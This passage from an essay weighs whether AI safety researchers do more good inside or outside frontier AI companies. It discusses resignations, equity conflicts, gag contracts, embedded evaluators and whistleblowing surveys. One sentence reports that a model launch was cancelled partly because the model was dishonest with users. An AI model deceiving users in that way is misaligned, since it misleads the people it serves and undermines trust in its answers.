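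METR's joint report on four companies supports Barnes's decision to leave OpenAI, because no employee of any of the four could have published it. But METR still cannot stop a launch, and nobody knows what Barnes might have stopped as a senior OpenAI employee.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks helped make current AI possible, wants many more people to leave the AI companies. He wrote *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) for researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He granted that staff have far more information and resources than the public, but he thought safety work at the companies was not slowing the AI race enough, and he did not expect enough regulation in time. In November he told CBS News, in *We're racing towards huge dangers*, that even the companies' safety staff were in some ways contributing to the danger.

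When a safety team fixes a fault in a model, it makes the public safer if the company would have launched the model anyway, but it brings the launch forward if the fault would have delayed it. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was dishonest with users, so a safety team that fixes such faults may bring launches forward. Fixing dangers that customers never notice seems less likely to have that effect.

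Bengio has an interest in the outcome because he is recruiting for LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. His most persuasive evidence is his admission that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

Following his advice would not necessarily improve oversight, because a safety researcher who leaves Anthropic to build a different kind of AI stops being an internal critic without becoming an external one.

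Joe Benton, who worked under Hubinger on Anthropic's safety team, left in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition makes every leading company underinvest in safety, and that the public will not demand restraint unless it can see what the companies are doing. He wants to show that independent checks are possible, so that companies have a reason to address the risks.

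Benton brings to METR day-to-day knowledge of how a safety team works, which visiting evaluators usually lack. He would also be judging the work of friends. If METR registered as an auditor under California's AB 1405, the law's 12-month rule would probably bar him from auditing Anthropic for his first year, when his knowledge would be freshest.

Other departures suggest that protest inside the companies is often weak. Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over a military contract that he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He told Liron Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, that people known within Google for caring about AI ethics had largely not acted. Some may have objected in ways he did not see. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter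 about how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), so a director reading the letter would not have known what to fix.

### Reasons for staying

Joe Carlsmith made the opposite move to Benton's. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains why he gave up a research job at a large funder of AI safety work to help design Claude's character. He thinks AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. But he also thinks leading companies are better placed than others to set an example in how they test for danger, share credible evidence of it and support regulation. He thinks the world is better off with Anthropic than without it, though he is less sure than he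 would like to be.

Carlsmith would not necessarily leave if he came to think the company was harmful. He knows people whose safety work seems valuable to him even though they work at places he thinks are probably harmful. It is reasonable to judge the job separately from the company, because the company will exist whether or not he works there. But this also makes the decision to stay harder to test, since even strong evidence against the company would not settle it.

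He did say that he would treat no longer being able to do the public writing he wants to do as a strong reason to leave Anthropic. Before joining, he agreed with the company that it would need to approve only his writing about his work there, and that he could otherwise write freely as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself. Hirschman would have approved of announcing the condition in advance, because doing so makes the threat of exit more believable.

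Hubinger's reasons have more to do with his job. In *evhub's shortform*, he wrote that his team's core responsibilities include finding places where Anthropic might be making a safety mistake, and he invited outsiders to suggest some. After Coxon resigned, Hubinger said that Anthropic was trying its best and that the risk from present models was low, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*. He worries about a future superintelligence. Someone with these views can sensibly stay, because there is still time to use the position.

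One reader doubted that Hubinger's team would challenge the core beliefs behind Anthropic's strategy. Anyone whose official role is to question a company's plans risks leaving such beliefs unchallenged. Hubinger's bluntness in September suggests that he still thinks independently, but colleagues can respect a critic without changing their plans, and he hasn't publicly identified a launch that his team delayed.

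Amodei makes a similar argument about the whole company, saying that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to raise the industry's standards. He says one result is that Anthropic played a key role in passing California's SB 53, at a time when supporting AI regulation was politically risky. He also says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of the law. SB 53 now protects safety staff who report dangers, so the strategy may have strengthened insiders well beyond Anthropic.

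Nathan Calvin, the critic he was answering, had pointed to evidence on the other side. Anthropic had sent Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and had remarked that "you can't do safety from second place". According to thezvi, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled both better. If safety always requires being first, as the remark suggests, any step that keeps Anthropic first counts as a step towards safety, which makes the argument hard to test.

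Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave his personal view of when the company should give up its place in the AI race in an interview quoted in the discussion of Carlsmith's post. He would want to stop if a model capable of unlimited harm showed concrete signs of malice. In less clear cases, he would ask what a pause would achieve, since governments and other companies might follow or might not take it seriously. Those are sensible questions, but they leave the decision to people who are still racing.

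Some people stay without protesting much. Coxon discussed his decision with many colleagues, and they broadly agreed that the industry's course was risky. He told TIME, in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that they stayed out of a kind of fatalism. They assumed the race would happen anyway and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. He found the risks easier to discuss at Anthropic than at OpenAI, where he thought a history of leaks had made people guarded.

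In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, Fortune reported. It is the largest case so far of staff speaking out while still employed, and it shows that many insiders would welcome outside restraint. But the signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, so employees were hardly defying management and needed little courage to sign.

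### Shares, contracts and silence

Most employees of these companies own shares in them, or expect to. For example, a researcher with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 by recommending a delay that cut their value by 10%. That is most of a year's pay for a mid-level engineer at Anthropic, based on a comment on Carlsmith's post that put current offers at about $550,000 a year. CBS News reports that Anthropic's flotation has since made many of its employees millionaires, and some billionaires.

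Carlsmith accepts that this is a real conflict of interest. He still decided to take the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and freedom. Another Anthropic employee replied that he did not notice his equity affecting him when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. A reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the Pittsburgh experiments support the reader's point. The employee also said that colleagues, status and the wish not to hurt anyone probably bias him more than money does. The experiments give this some support, since they found no clear effect from pay.

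Owning shares could help an insider persuade colleagues, who would know that the person asking for a delay stood to lose as much as they did. But the same shares make a safety officer less believable to the public. Carlsmith mentions the option of paying safety staff the same total in cash. This would remove their direct stake in the share price but not their fear of losing a well-paid job.

Contracts also affect who speaks out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused anyway. OpenAI dropped the terms after the press exposed them. That July, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to regulators. OpenAI said it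 had never tried to prevent such disclosures. Silence from people who left OpenAI before mid-2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were content.

### Some access without the job

Some safety researchers think that people accept too readily that they must choose between working inside an AI company and staying outside it. A job at an AI company comes with access to unreleased models, computing power, knowledge of the company's plans and some influence over its decisions. It also comes with shares, secrecy and friends who work there. A company could offer some of these without the others. For example, it could give an academic access to a model's internal workings, or give an evaluator a desk in its office, without employing either of them. People with such arrangements are partial insiders, and embedded evaluators are the best-known kind.

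Partial insiders can suit work that neither insiders nor outsiders do well alone. At a company with only a few dozen safety-minded employees, those people may spend all their time installing safeguards. Outsiders could invent and test new methods on public models, then hand them over to the company. Sensitive research may need access to the company's own models, but the researcher doesn't need company shares or a vote on launches.

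The usual objection to special arrangements is security, because each one could leak secrets. But companies already restrict what different groups of employees can see, so they have many of the controls they need. A harder problem is that companies grant access more readily than influence, as METR's terms at Anthropic show. Employees could also face more risk, because they would have more of the kind of conversations with outsiders that preceded OpenAI's three dismissals.

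### Asking people who have not resigned

Surveys can reach people who never write a resignation letter. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what leading developers should do. Fifty-one (55%) replied. Of those, 98% agreed at least somewhat that developers should commission third-party audits of their models. On average, respondents agreed with every statement, including one in favour of an internal audit team that reports to the board.

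Even if all 41 people who did not reply had opposed third-party audits, supporters would have made up 54% of those invited. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and they did not have to choose between an inside auditor and an outside one. The survey also predates embedded evaluators and nearly all the disputes at OpenAI, so it shows little more than that experts wanted both kinds of oversight in principle.

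The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (November 2025) published companies' own answers about their whistleblowing procedures. OpenAI had a public policy. Anthropic and xAI had unpublished policies, though Anthropic has since published its policy. The Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. These answers come from management, and staff may not feel able to raise concerns even if their company has a good policy.

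*Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their internal reporting policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. It reports that many employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. One interviewee said that it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedure. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, rather than dismissal. A law against retaliation is less useful against such consequences, because an employee would struggle to prove that being moved to a duller project, for example, was a punishment. The interviewees may not be typical, since people with complaints have more reason to talk to campaigners.

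The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders with concerns, has documented six named and 16 anonymous cases of people speaking up. AIWI says anonymous reports through journalists far outnumbered public ones over 12 months. It has also invited staff at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to take an anonymous survey. To keep out impostors, AIWI is recruiting through verified contacts and asking questions that only someone inside the industry could easily answer. The survey could produce the first useful figures across companies, but volunteers reached through a whistleblowing group will probably be more worried than their colleagues.

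### What neither side can see

People who resign publicly differed from their colleagues before they resigned. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 think it is reckless. If 20 of those 200 and four of the other 800 resign with a public statement, then 83% of the public leavers think the company is reckless, compared with 18% of the staff who remain. A journalist who interviewed only the leavers would get a badly distorted picture of the staff, even if every leaver told the truth.

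Testimony from those who stay has the opposite bias, because people who found the company intolerable have left and those who remain have had time to get used to it. Some worried staff keep quiet because of their shares, visas or families, or because they hope to win a later argument. Coxon's account of his colleagues partly corrects for this, but he presumably talked most to people he expected to understand him.

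Barnes cannot know which OpenAI decisions she would have changed by staying, or Hubinger whether resigning would have influenced Anthropic more than his work has. People who have switched between inside and outside roles are better placed to compare them, but Benton wrote before he started at METR and Carlsmith before he started at Anthropic, so both were predicting how useful they would be. It would be worth asking each of them, after a year or two in the new job, to name a decision that went differently because they were there.
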